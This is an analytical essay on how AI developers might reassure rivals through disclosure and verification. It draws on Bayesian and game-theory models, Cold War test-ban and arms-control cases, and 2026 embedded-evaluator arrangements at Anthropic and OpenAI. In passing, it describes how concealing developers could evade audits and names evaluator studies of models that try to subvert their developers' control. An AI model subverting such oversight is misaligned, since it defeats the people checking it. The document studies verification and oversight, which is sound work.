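The slowdown from repeatable training, or from switching on a chip's protected mode, therefore does little to make the evidence convincing, because it slows honest and concealing developers by the same few percent. The difference between them is that a concealing developer risks being caught by an auditor, while an honest one risks only a false alarm. Engineers can make verification much cheaper without weakening the evidence, and spending heavily on it proves very little if the developer still chooses what to show.

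Dean and Larsen's plan to put compute figures in documents that carry penalties for misreporting comes closer to what Yoder describes. It ties the developer's hands and penalizes only companies that lie. But the plan depends on somebody imposing the penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit, and a government might likewise spare a company whose lie seemed to benefit the country.

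### How far a disclosure should move a rival

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds that the developer is benign, after the disclosure = odds before × (share of benign developers who would disclose ÷ share of concealing developers who would disclose)

This section considers whether a cheat would choose to produce falsified evidence, since the earlier calculation covered only whether one could. Honest developers may also decline to provide evidence, because they have secrets to protect.

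Suppose a rival starts with even odds, and 60% of benign developers would disclose. The table shows three kinds of disclosure, with invented figures for how many concealing developers would make each one:

| Disclosure | Concealing developers who would make it | Belief that the developer is benign, if it discloses | The same belief, if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs that the developer selects | 60% | 50% | 50% |
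| Logs that an independent auditor checks | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Full accounting for every chip | 5% | 92% | 30% |

A developer that is hiding jobs loses nothing by publishing selected logs, because it can leave those jobs out. A rival should therefore infer nothing about the developer's intentions from the logs, even if every entry is true. An audit deters some of these developers, but others would risk one because their secret work runs on chips the auditor will never visit. Full accounting leaves few places to run secret work, so almost no developer with jobs to hide would agree to it, but it is the hardest of the three to provide.

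Not publishing is also evidence, and it becomes stronger evidence as disclosure becomes normal. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be benign or concealing. If 90% of benign developers published audited logs and 30% of concealing ones did, a developer that published nothing would have only a 12.5% chance of being benign. This would put pressure on concealing developers to publish something. If 60% of them did, the chance that a developer with published logs was benign would fall from 75% to 60%. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises this problem, in which signals change their meaning as people respond to perverse incentives, and the more basic question of how easily someone can fake them. Audits would have to become stricter as they became more common.

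Yoder points out a difficulty that the arithmetic leaves out, which is that a rival often can't tell which issue a friendly act concerns. A company might publish audited logs to please regulators, win cautious customers or recruit safety researchers. These are respectable reasons, but they are weak evidence of what the company would do to a foreign rival.

People also don't update their beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires. In Quek's experiments, signals with sunk, installment or tied-hands costs were more credible than free ones only when the cost was high. Signals with reducible costs were more credible even when the cost was low. If governments react in the same way, a modest disclosure might not make a developer any more credible, even though the calculation implies a small gain.

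### Fear and ambition

A rival that believes the developer may still carry on as before. Whether belief changes its behaviour depends on what it wants. Suppose the developer and the rival each choose to restrain their AI work or to race, and the rival values the outcomes like this:

| | Developer restrains | Developer races |
|---|---|---|
| Rival restrains | 3 | 0 |
| Rival races | 2 | 1 |

The rival likes joint restraint best and fears restraining alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. If *p* is the probability that the developer restrains, the rival expects 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Restraint is better when

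3*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > ½

The rival shows restraint once it thinks the developer is more likely than not to do the same. If it initially puts that chance at exactly 50%, any informative disclosure could change its mind.

Swapping the 3 and the 2 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the rival would rather race alone than share in restraint. The rival expects 2*p* from restraint and 1 + 2*p* from racing. Racing is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*, so no proof can make restraint its best reply.

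The two games describe different motives for racing. A fearful rival races because it expects others to race, so proof of the developer's restraint can remove its reason. The same proof only leads an ambitious rival, which wants to win, to expect an easier win. An outside observer may not be able to tell the two rivals apart until one of them receives good evidence.

The more a rival fears restraining alone, the more confident it must be before it restrains. If restraining alone would be a disaster, worth −3 instead of 0, the rival needs to be 80% confident. In the disclosure example, an audited log would leave it at 67%, so it would keep racing, while full accounting would bring it to 92%, enough for it to restrain.

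These figures also assume that a benign developer restrains itself, but a developer with good intentions might still work at full speed. If one in five benign developers would race anyway, the chance of restraint is 53% after an audited log and 74% after full accounting. The rival that needs 80% would keep racing in both cases. Chip attestation doesn't address this problem, because a developer can attest to all of its training and still be racing. A report showing that a company has moved its computing away from capabilities research would be direct evidence of restraint.

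Even proof of present restraint may not reassure a rival about the future. Yoder notes that a rising state often cooperates because others still constrain it, and may stop once it is strong enough. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A country's behaviour under today's constraints may reveal little about how it would act after gaining a decisive advantage through AI. They also describe a type shift problem, in which intentions change because new leaders take charge or power changes the existing ones.

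Both problems apply to companies. A log from September reflects the choices of whoever ran the company then, and a government could take over the company in October. Some foreign officials may already treat a company and its government as one actor. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts repeatedly connected Google DeepMind's abilities with the power of the American state. Someone who makes that connection would judge even a sincere promise from a company partly by what the US government might do with the company's models.

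Patell and Guest nevertheless think partial reassurance could be enough to prevent a war. An adversary is unlikely to be sure that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that Americans would use it to destroy other countries, so it might need only a little more confidence to decide against attacking. It may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the reassurance has to last only until then. A rival deciding whether to slow its own research needs more confidence than one deciding whether to start a war, so the same disclosure could prevent an attack without slowing the race.

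### Small steps before large ones

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of mutual distrust in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, and described it as an arms race in reverse. One side takes conciliatory steps of various kinds without waiting for an agreement, and takes greater risks only as its opponent responds. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. President Kennedy knew the book when he made an overture to Moscow in 1963.

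Political scientists later worked out when such steps should succeed. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take more risk for cooperation than untrustworthy players are, an argument he developed in a 2005 book. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain his model using the payoffs above, each reduced by one, which doesn't change the players' choices. Benign players have the fearful rival's preferences, and hostile players have the ambitious rival's. Neither player knows the other's type.

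The players meet twice, and less is at stake the first time. Let *t* be each player's initial belief that the other is benign, and let α be the importance of the first meeting compared with the second. Cooperation in the first meeting identifies a benign player reliably if α lies in the right range. For these payoffs and *t* below one half, that range works out as

2*t* < α < 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*)

Below the range, a hostile player would cooperate once to set up a more valuable betrayal. Above it, even a benign player would not risk cooperating. If *t* is 20%, the first meeting has to matter 40% to 67% as much as the second. If *t* is 10%, the range is 20% to 25%.

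The upper limit is always higher than the lower one, so a suitable first step always exists. Kydd concluded that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range becomes very narrow when trust is low, and real governments can't measure α. A developer facing a deeply suspicious rival could easily choose a step that is too small to show benign intent or too risky to take.

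Yoder and Haynes tested the model with people in a laboratory. Cooperative signals worked best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much smaller than in the theory. Even the most credible signals left players quite uncertain, and many benign pairs still competed. Low initial trust also made cooperation much harder, although perfectly rational players should have overcome it by starting smaller. If this carries over to governments, one-sided proof would work least well between the United States and China, where it is most needed.

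In Kydd's model, both players act in the first meeting, so each learns about the other. A developer that discloses alone learns nothing about its rival unless the rival responds.

Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, studied three unilateral initiatives by the United States and the Soviet Union. Their advice partly conflicts with Osgood's. They recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, because such steps show genuine interest and so make a response more likely. Osgood's reversible steps are safer, but a rival can reasonably wonder how long they will last.

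When a developer publishes a record, it permanently gives up that secret, but it can stop publishing new records whenever it likes. The rival would need those later records to be reassured about next year. A fixed timetable, a long contract with an auditor or a legal duty to continue would make stopping harder.

The developer also controls what it reveals, which makes voluntary transparency easy to dispute. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) propose a remedy they call demonstrative verification. A state makes a precise public commitment, publishes a detailed protocol for checking it, and lets anyone watch with publicly available tools such as commercial satellites. The state carries out the checks alone, but in a way that can withstand a challenge.

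In their main example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to keep at least 200 of them empty:

1. It publishes a list of all the silos and a fingerprint for each entry on its secret list of empty ones.
2. Every six months, a public source of random numbers picks an entry. This could be a European lottery draw, or a service run by the University of Chile that uses earthquake signals among other data.
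3. The state reveals which silo the entry refers to.
4. A day later, it opens that silo for satellites to photograph.

A day is too short to remove a missile unnoticed. If 50 of the supposedly empty silos held missiles, each demonstration would have a 25% chance of picking one, and four demonstrations over two years would have a 68% chance of picking at least one.

If a rival refuses to choose which training records to check, an AI developer could also use public random numbers to select them, so that nobody could accuse the developer of choosing flattering samples. The comparison fails when the selected record has to be verified. Satellites can't observe a calculation, so someone the rival trusts still has to confirm that the record is true.

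### The dispute over going first

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower frontier development, and American commentators began to argue about what this would mean for China. The commentators mostly discussed restraint, not disclosure, but their positions imply different views of how much one-sided proof is worth.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) treats the problem mainly as one of fear. Wagman, a specialist in AI policy and money laundering at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident the other is constrained too. She thinks both governments share an interest in avoiding catastrophe and should agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown. In her view, evaluators placed inside a company may help settle matters there, but not between rivals.

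Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, are more optimistic about the incentives and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. If the governments agree, better evidence could matter a lot. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" (holding back China's AI development) to get a mutual deal.

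In terms of the game, Goldstein and Salib are saying that China values joint restraint on those terms less than its alternatives. Better terms or a credible threat might change this, but perfect evidence that American laboratories had slowed down would not. Once the terms were acceptable, the evidence would become valuable, because China would want to know whether the Americans were keeping their side of the deal.

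This suggests a good argument against disclosing first. Beijing might open its own data centres in exchange for access to American ones, so a developer that offers access for nothing weakens its government's negotiating position. The argument is stronger for full accounting and inspections than for a fortnightly table of percentages, which has little value in a negotiation.

The records may also help a competitor. CSET acknowledges a tension between transparency and security, and Yoder notes that reassurance often makes even an honest sender more vulnerable. An auditor can keep training methods secret, but the conclusions may be sensitive too. Suppose a developer proves that it has completed a training run ten times larger than anyone expected, and that the model is a harmless coding assistant. A rival may believe both claims and become more frightened, because it has learned how far behind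 it is. Patell and Guest say that restraint is easier to demonstrate when an adversary is unsure whether America is on track for a decisive advantage, and this disclosure would reduce that uncertainty. Publishing shares of computing instead of totals would limit the damage, but a rival that fears a single secret model would want the totals.

China may also have its own reasons not to respond. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects Beijing to conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses, to keep the United States from predicting its progress and to avoid a clash before China is ready. A country following that strategy would not reciprocate even if it fully believed an American disclosure, so its silence would not show that the evidence had failed to convince it.

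One-sided steps can also look weak or insincere. Bidgood and Revill report that governments have often met them with disdain or dismissed them as propaganda. They recommend telling the other side privately before any announcement, and choosing a time when both sides are at a similar stage of building up their forces. They think nuclear powers are unlikely to respond at present because they are busy modernising their arsenals. AI developers are expanding even faster, which is a reason to expect only a modest response from them.

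Patell and Guest reject the idea that reassuring an adversary is an undue concession. Reassurance is meant to make war less likely, which benefits the country that offers it. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning. This argument is persuasive for a government but less so for a company. Yoder points out that a party has a reason to reassure another only if the other could otherwise harm it. The whole country faces the risk that a frightened state will sabotage data centres or start a war, but the developer that discloses bears the expense, and its domestic competitors share the benefit. Governments that want such disclosures may therefore have to pay for them or require them.

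Going first can be worthwhile even without an immediate response. A leading company can establish a format that others copy, and companies that still disclose nothing then look worse. A disclosure also gives negotiators definitions, measurements and a record of what went wrong, which they wouldn't have if everyone waited for a treaty. Bidgood and Revill recommend that states spell out the limits of their initiatives, show that they have fulfilled them even if nobody responds, and link them to future talks. In an annex to their study, Rabia Akhtar argues from the experience of India and Pakistan that unilateral steps can be useful without leading to an agreement, because they gain time and make a tense period more predictable.

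Osgood's approach offers a reasonable compromise. A developer could publish audited shares of its computing now and reserve full accounting and site visits for a rival that offers something similar. It would reveal few secrets and keep most of its bargaining power. But the audited shares might not persuade a badly frightened rival to slow down, and the developer would be withholding the evidence that could.

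## What happened when one state opened up first?

In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union unilaterally stopped testing nuclear weapons, then let American scientists install instruments near its main test site as evidence. The United States kept testing for another seven years. Other gestures from the same period had very different results, and comparing them gives some idea of what makes a rival respond.

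### The Soviet test moratorium

On 28 July 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing on 6 August. The pause would last until the new year, or longer if the United States joined in. The United States did not join, but Gorbachev kept extending the pause, which lasted nearly 19 months. The United States conducted more than 20 tests in that time.

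Bidgood and Revill found several reasons for the cold reception. Nikita Khrushchev had begun a similar pause in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later, and many of Reagan's officials were determined not to be deceived again. Gorbachev also announced his pause publicly only a day after writing the letter. Jack Matlock, who later became ambassador to Moscow, called this typical Soviet procedure when Moscow expected no agreement. The White House acted in much the same way, hurrying out an invitation just before Gorbachev's announcement for Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the offer as a distraction.

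Reagan thought the Soviets gave up nothing by pausing because they had just finished a series of tests. The test counts partly fit his view. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, count 61 Soviet underground explosions from 1984 through 1987, against 62 American ones. The Soviets therefore tested about twice a month outside the pause, while the Americans tested a little more than once a month.

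But the pause was politically difficult for Gorbachev. FBIS (1986), a US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, noted that he made an unusual effort to justify the August 1986 extension to the Soviet public, and thought he might face pressure to resume testing.

In public, Reagan cited doubts about verification. In a December 1985 directive, he gave a different reason, which was that the United States would have to test nuclear weapons for as long as it relied on them. If that was the real obstacle, better evidence from Moscow could not have removed it.

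### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, took the public objection at face value and tried to answer it. On 28 May 1986, it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and the first station opened on 9 July near Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan.

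The Soviet military strongly opposed the project. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov pushed it through, but he had to promise to switch the monitors off if Soviet testing resumed (Hoffman, *The Glasnost tours*, 2010). The Communist Party's Central Committee approved the plan and ordered its propaganda department to publicise it with an interview in *Pravda* and television footage from a station (National Security Archive, *CPSU CC Resolution*, 1986). So the stations were a publicity exercise, as Reagan's officials suspected, but they also produced real data.

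Seismic stations around the world can detect an underground explosion of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. That was the limit set by the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in 1974. Both said they were observing it, although the US Senate had not ratified it. Smaller explosions are harder to detect from abroad, and a country might hide one by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

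The Kazakh stations stood about 200 kilometres from the test site. With sensitive instruments in boreholes, they could detect explosions of only a few tons there, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). Ruling out secret tests in the rest of the country would have taken many more stations. Cochran, the project's organiser, cited an estimate in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if the explosions were muffled. One of the scientists behind that estimate was also the project's chief technical adviser.

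The stations also produced evidence about an older accusation, that the Soviets had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit. To estimate the power of an explosion, seismologists first convert the ground movement into a magnitude:

magnitude = log(*A* ÷ *T*) + *C*

*A* is the largest movement in the first few seconds, *T* is the length of one wave cycle, and *C* corrects for distance. They then work out the explosive power *q*, in kilotons, from

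magnitude = *a* + *b* log *q* + bias

where *a* and *b* come from past explosions of known power. The bias term allows for the local geology. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under Kazakhstan carries them well, so a Soviet test looks bigger than an American test of the same size. Alaska's rock also carries waves well. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American explosion there in 1965, they got 300 kilotons.

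American analysts corrected for this in Soviet tests, but Cochran argued that they had not corrected enough. The new stations could help check the correction because they recorded American explosions in Nevada, and a wave weakens as much travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does in the other direction. His early data suggested that the Soviets had kept to the limit. In *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, Cochran (1990) reminded the Senate that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had reached the same conclusion in 1988, drawing on a large body of statistical work.

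### Who believed the evidence

NRDC's project impressed some members of Congress. Moderates such as Les Aspin saw it as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, the first binding moratorium it had adopted. NRDC attributed the vote partly to its project, though advocacy groups tend to claim credit for such victories. But House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October.

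The administration obstructed the project. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada stations only if they first watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the method it favoured for measuring explosive yield. They refused and received seven-day visas. In California, they chose the sites from slides, rock samples and maps.

By December 1986, Soviet leaders were preparing to resume testing. The Wilson Center's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee Resolution* (1986), a secret draft from that month, gave officials a week to propose tests for the coming year. The United States tested again in early February 1987, and the Soviets followed on 26 February. Before each Soviet test, a military officer flew to the Kazakh stations to shut down and seal the instruments. Getting the scientists back afterwards took so long that the stations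 were off about half the time that spring.

Cochran thought this did little harm, because the aim was to detect secret tests and the Soviets were now telling his group about theirs in advance. That is a fair defence of an experiment, but a monitor that the host can switch off is of little use as a safeguard against a host that wants to cheat. The arrangement was tolerable mainly because the Soviets could not switch off the stations in other countries.

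The US and Soviet governments cooperated officially in 1988. After visiting each other's test sites in January, they held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion on the other's territory. The Soviet explosion was at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. They used seismic readings and the American method, which measures how fast the shock wave spreads through rock close to the bomb, and also exchanged the yields of five past tests. The US government kept the results classified, although Cochran said the Soviet government did not object to publishing them.

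By then the US government had taken over the funding of the seismic programme. In 1974 American estimates of large Soviet tests could be wrong by a factor of two. By 1990, stations inside the Soviet Union and data from past tests had reduced the uncertainty to about 15%, by Cochran's estimate. The Senate approved the 1974 treaty in September 1990, along with a companion treaty on peaceful explosions.

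Neither treaty stopped testing, and some American officials had wanted that outcome. Frank Gaffney, who had worked on arms control policy in Reagan's Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that time spent on irrelevant monitoring techniques would make it easier to fend off a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that verification was never the main obstacle to a ban, because successive administrations wanted to keep developing new weapons. Paine worked for NRDC. The United States stopped testing only in the autumn of 1992, after Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed. Its last test, in October 1990, had followed a radiation leak and large protests in Kazakhstan.

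Historians generally credit the Soviet initiative with improving the diplomatic atmosphere. Bidgood and Revill think it helped to revive talks on testing limits, and cite Alan Collins's view that Moscow's persistence began to wear down Western distrust. Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, credit the joint seismic project with getting stalled negotiations moving. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, also argues that such networks of scientists mattered, though many observers consider their influence negligible. The case that scientists had influence is much stronger for the talks on measurement than for the end of American testing.

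### The visit to the Krasnoyarsk radar

In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three Democratic congressmen, with four staff members and two scientists, spend four hours at an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Reagan administration said the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. Under that treaty, radars that gave early warning of an attack had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, but this one was deep inland. The Soviets said it was for tracking satellites.

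The visitors took about 1,000 photographs and brought home concrete samples. They found shoddy workmanship and no protection against a nuclear blast, and judged that the radar was unlikely ever to direct a missile defence. They concluded that it did not violate the treaty "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987).

They were wrong about the treaty, and Soviet officials knew it. Nine months earlier Katayev (1986), who worked for the Central Committee, had written in an internal note that the radar violated the treaty because its antenna faced inland. Hoffman reports that the CIA had also worked out that it was an early-warning radar, which the Soviets had built in the wrong place to save money and to be near transport. The Christian Science Monitor's *Radar enigma* reports that even the best-informed visitor, Anthony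 Battista, considered early warning its most likely purpose.

The radar violated the treaty because of its position and direction. Both were visible from outside, so four hours inside the building could not settle whether there was a violation. Both governments had misdescribed the radar in different ways, and the visit did undermine the administration's more alarming claim, that it would guide interceptors.

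Washington did not soften its position, and within days the Senate repeated its demand that Moscow dismantle the radar (Reagan Library, 1987). Moscow halted construction that autumn, but in November senior Soviet leaders still hoped to trade the radar for American concessions (National Security Archive, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*). The United States refused to sign any strategic arms agreement until the Soviets resolved the matter (State Department, *Editorial Note*).

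In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, finally told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation. He said the leadership had taken four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman doubts this, since Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 memo himself. Hoffman credits Velikhov's campaign for openness with the admission, but the American refusal to sign was probably at least as important.

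The Soviets sometimes refused access for reasons other than guilt. In February 1987 the Central Committee turned down Velikhov's proposal to show Americans the Sary Shagan test site, where the Pentagon claimed the Soviets had lasers that could attack satellites. The committee's staff warned that visitors would quickly see how old the equipment was. When Americans visited in July 1989, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel found lasers comparable to ordinary industrial ones. An AI developer might likewise refuse an audit to hide that it is further behind than its investors believe.

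### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical ones off surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar cuts, including all Soviet nuclear artillery shells and mines. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further reductions a day apart in January 1992. These steps are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

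Bush had phoned Gorbachev on the day of the speech, giving him no more notice than Gorbachev had given Reagan in 1985. But the circumstances were far better, because the two countries had just signed a major treaty on strategic weapons and both wanted to save money. A failed coup in Moscow that August had also made Bush's advisers worry about who controlled the Soviet arsenal.

Bush gave up little by moving first. According to Bidgood and Revill, the US Navy already wanted to remove nuclear missiles from its surface ships, NATO allies were pressing for withdrawals, and Bush was ready to go ahead even if Moscow did nothing. Many senior Soviet officials doubted that the offer was genuine, but an internal estimate that Gorbachev's cuts would save about 11 billion roubles may have helped win them over.

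Bush announced in July 1992 that the United States had finished withdrawing the weapons from ships and overseas bases. Russia later said it had reduced its tactical arsenal by three-quarters, but it has never published an inventory, and American officials have repeatedly questioned whether it kept all its promises. Neither side had agreed to inspections, and satellites can show whether bombers are on alert but not how many warheads are in a bunker.

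| First move | Cost to the side that moved | Quality of the evidence | Response | Main causes of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | 19 months without tests, and pressure at home | Good for large tests, which foreign stations could detect | An American moratorium after seven years | Congress, and the end of the Cold War |
| Seismic stations, 1986 | Some military secrecy | Very good near the test site, while switched on | Official joint measurements after two years | Partly the scientists' work, partly Reagan's own interest in measuring yields |
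| Krasnoyarsk visit, 1987 | Embarrassment | Direct, but largely irrelevant to the treaty | No concession | American pressure, and Soviet reformers |
| American tactical cuts, 1991 | Small | Public promises without inspections | Similar Soviet cuts after eight days | The coup, budgets and friendlier relations |

Of the four cases, the one with the weakest evidence drew the fastest response. Four cases from one rivalry can't establish a rule, but they fit the earlier argument that proof helps more when a rival is fearful than when it is ambitious. In 1991 each side already wanted what the other was offering. In 1985 Reagan wanted to keep testing, and he still wanted to after the seismometers removed one of his arguments.

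### Explosions and training runs

The Soviet evidence had an advantage that an AI developer's would lack, because foreign seismologists could already detect a large underground test without Moscow's help. If the Soviets had broken their moratorium with such a test, instruments in many countries would have recorded the ground movement. The Kazakh stations improved on this existing check.

A training run leaves no comparable trace for outsiders to detect. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that outsiders can see the buildings and power supply, but the same cluster may do both commercial and military work. In that respect a data centre resembles the Krasnoyarsk radar more than the test site, although the direction the radar faced gave a clue to its purpose.

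Seismometers also revealed little that a host needed to protect, because they worked from 200 kilometres away and measured the size of an explosion, not the design of the bomb. A verifier of a training run has to get much closer to the host's secrets. Information barriers might limit the exposure, but Daley warns that even a series of narrow reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and that future AI systems may extract more from the stored data than anyone can today.

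Measuring explosions became easier with practice because, once seismologists knew how the rock under Kazakhstan carried waves, the relationship between magnitude and explosive power stayed the same. The relationship between computing and an AI model's abilities, however, changes as training methods improve. Reasoning models can also gain abilities by using more computing when they answer questions, which leaves no new training run to detect.

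Even good measurements left room for political argument. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. Opponents of a ban later argued that any chance of muffling an explosion made a treaty unverifiable, while supporters stressed how hard muffling would be. Daley expects similar disputes over what size of hidden training run a monitor must be able to detect.

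The seismic project offers one encouraging precedent for AI. Scientists from rival countries went from a signed agreement to a working station in six weeks, without waiting for a treaty, and learned things that both governments later used. Joint work on AI monitoring could start the same way, but it would have to produce results faster than the international group of experts that spent two decades developing ideas for verifying a complete test ban. Daley distinguishes information from warning, and a rival that learns of a dangerous training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model has received only information.

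## What have AI developers disclosed without waiting for rivals?

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to let outside evaluators work inside it. This is the first of three steps towards slower AI development proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the only one Anthropic could take without partners. In the first step, each leading company gives a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with some help from their governments. In the third, those governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

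Amodei considers this step the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments. They would also report incidents and help assess the company's training methods and finished models. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The evidence comes from people who read records and question employees, so a company can start providing it within weeks, without new chips or cryptography.

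### The terms at Anthropic

The first announcement came a month later, on 15 October, when Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, the nonprofit that also studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The six-member METR team has company equipment and a place to work. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

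*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). For its study of research speed, METR had the right to disclose any such redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. SecureBio and Accenture also work with Anthropic as evaluators, and Anthropic is in early talks with several others.

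Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A rival trying to check a training run would ask about both compute and training. Anthropic had published percentages for one week of its research computing in September. Under the new arrangement, the evaluators may see much more than that, but a rival sees only their conclusions.

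In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), and more general pacing of frontier development. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. Until it does, Anthropic can reverse those steps at any time. A law would bind both Anthropic and its competitors.

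### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the evaluator plan a "great idea" and said his company would follow suit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, dates this pledge to 12 September as well. On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ a good deal from METR's at Anthropic:

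| Evaluator and company | Arrangement | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access close to that of the company's risk team | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions |
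| METR at OpenAI | Access to one selected training run in the first phase | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, unpaid | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions, and no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Specialists in analysing the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

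Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and will give the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research accepted an unusual rule that it may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

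The evaluator's right to describe these limits is valuable because readers of an ordinary voluntary disclosure don't know what the developer left out. Here the evaluator can at least tell them where information is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that right an essential part of the agreement.

METR's work at OpenAI also covers reinforcement learning, a stage that the cryptographic proposals handle badly. METR can examine copies of the model from different points in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, along with samples of the model's attempts at tasks and OpenAI's monitoring records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for examining models this early because some of the worst incidents begin long before release, and tests of the finished model come too late to catch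 them.

But METR is looking for misbehaviour by the model, while a rival state worries at least as much about misbehaviour by the developer. Even a careful study of one selected run cannot show whether there was another.

### Did Anthropic's pledge cause OpenAI's?

The timing suggests that it did. Altman praised Amodei's proposal and, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports, used nearly the same phrase, "employee-like access". Amodei calls his theory of why this sort of thing happens the "race to the top". When somebody accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

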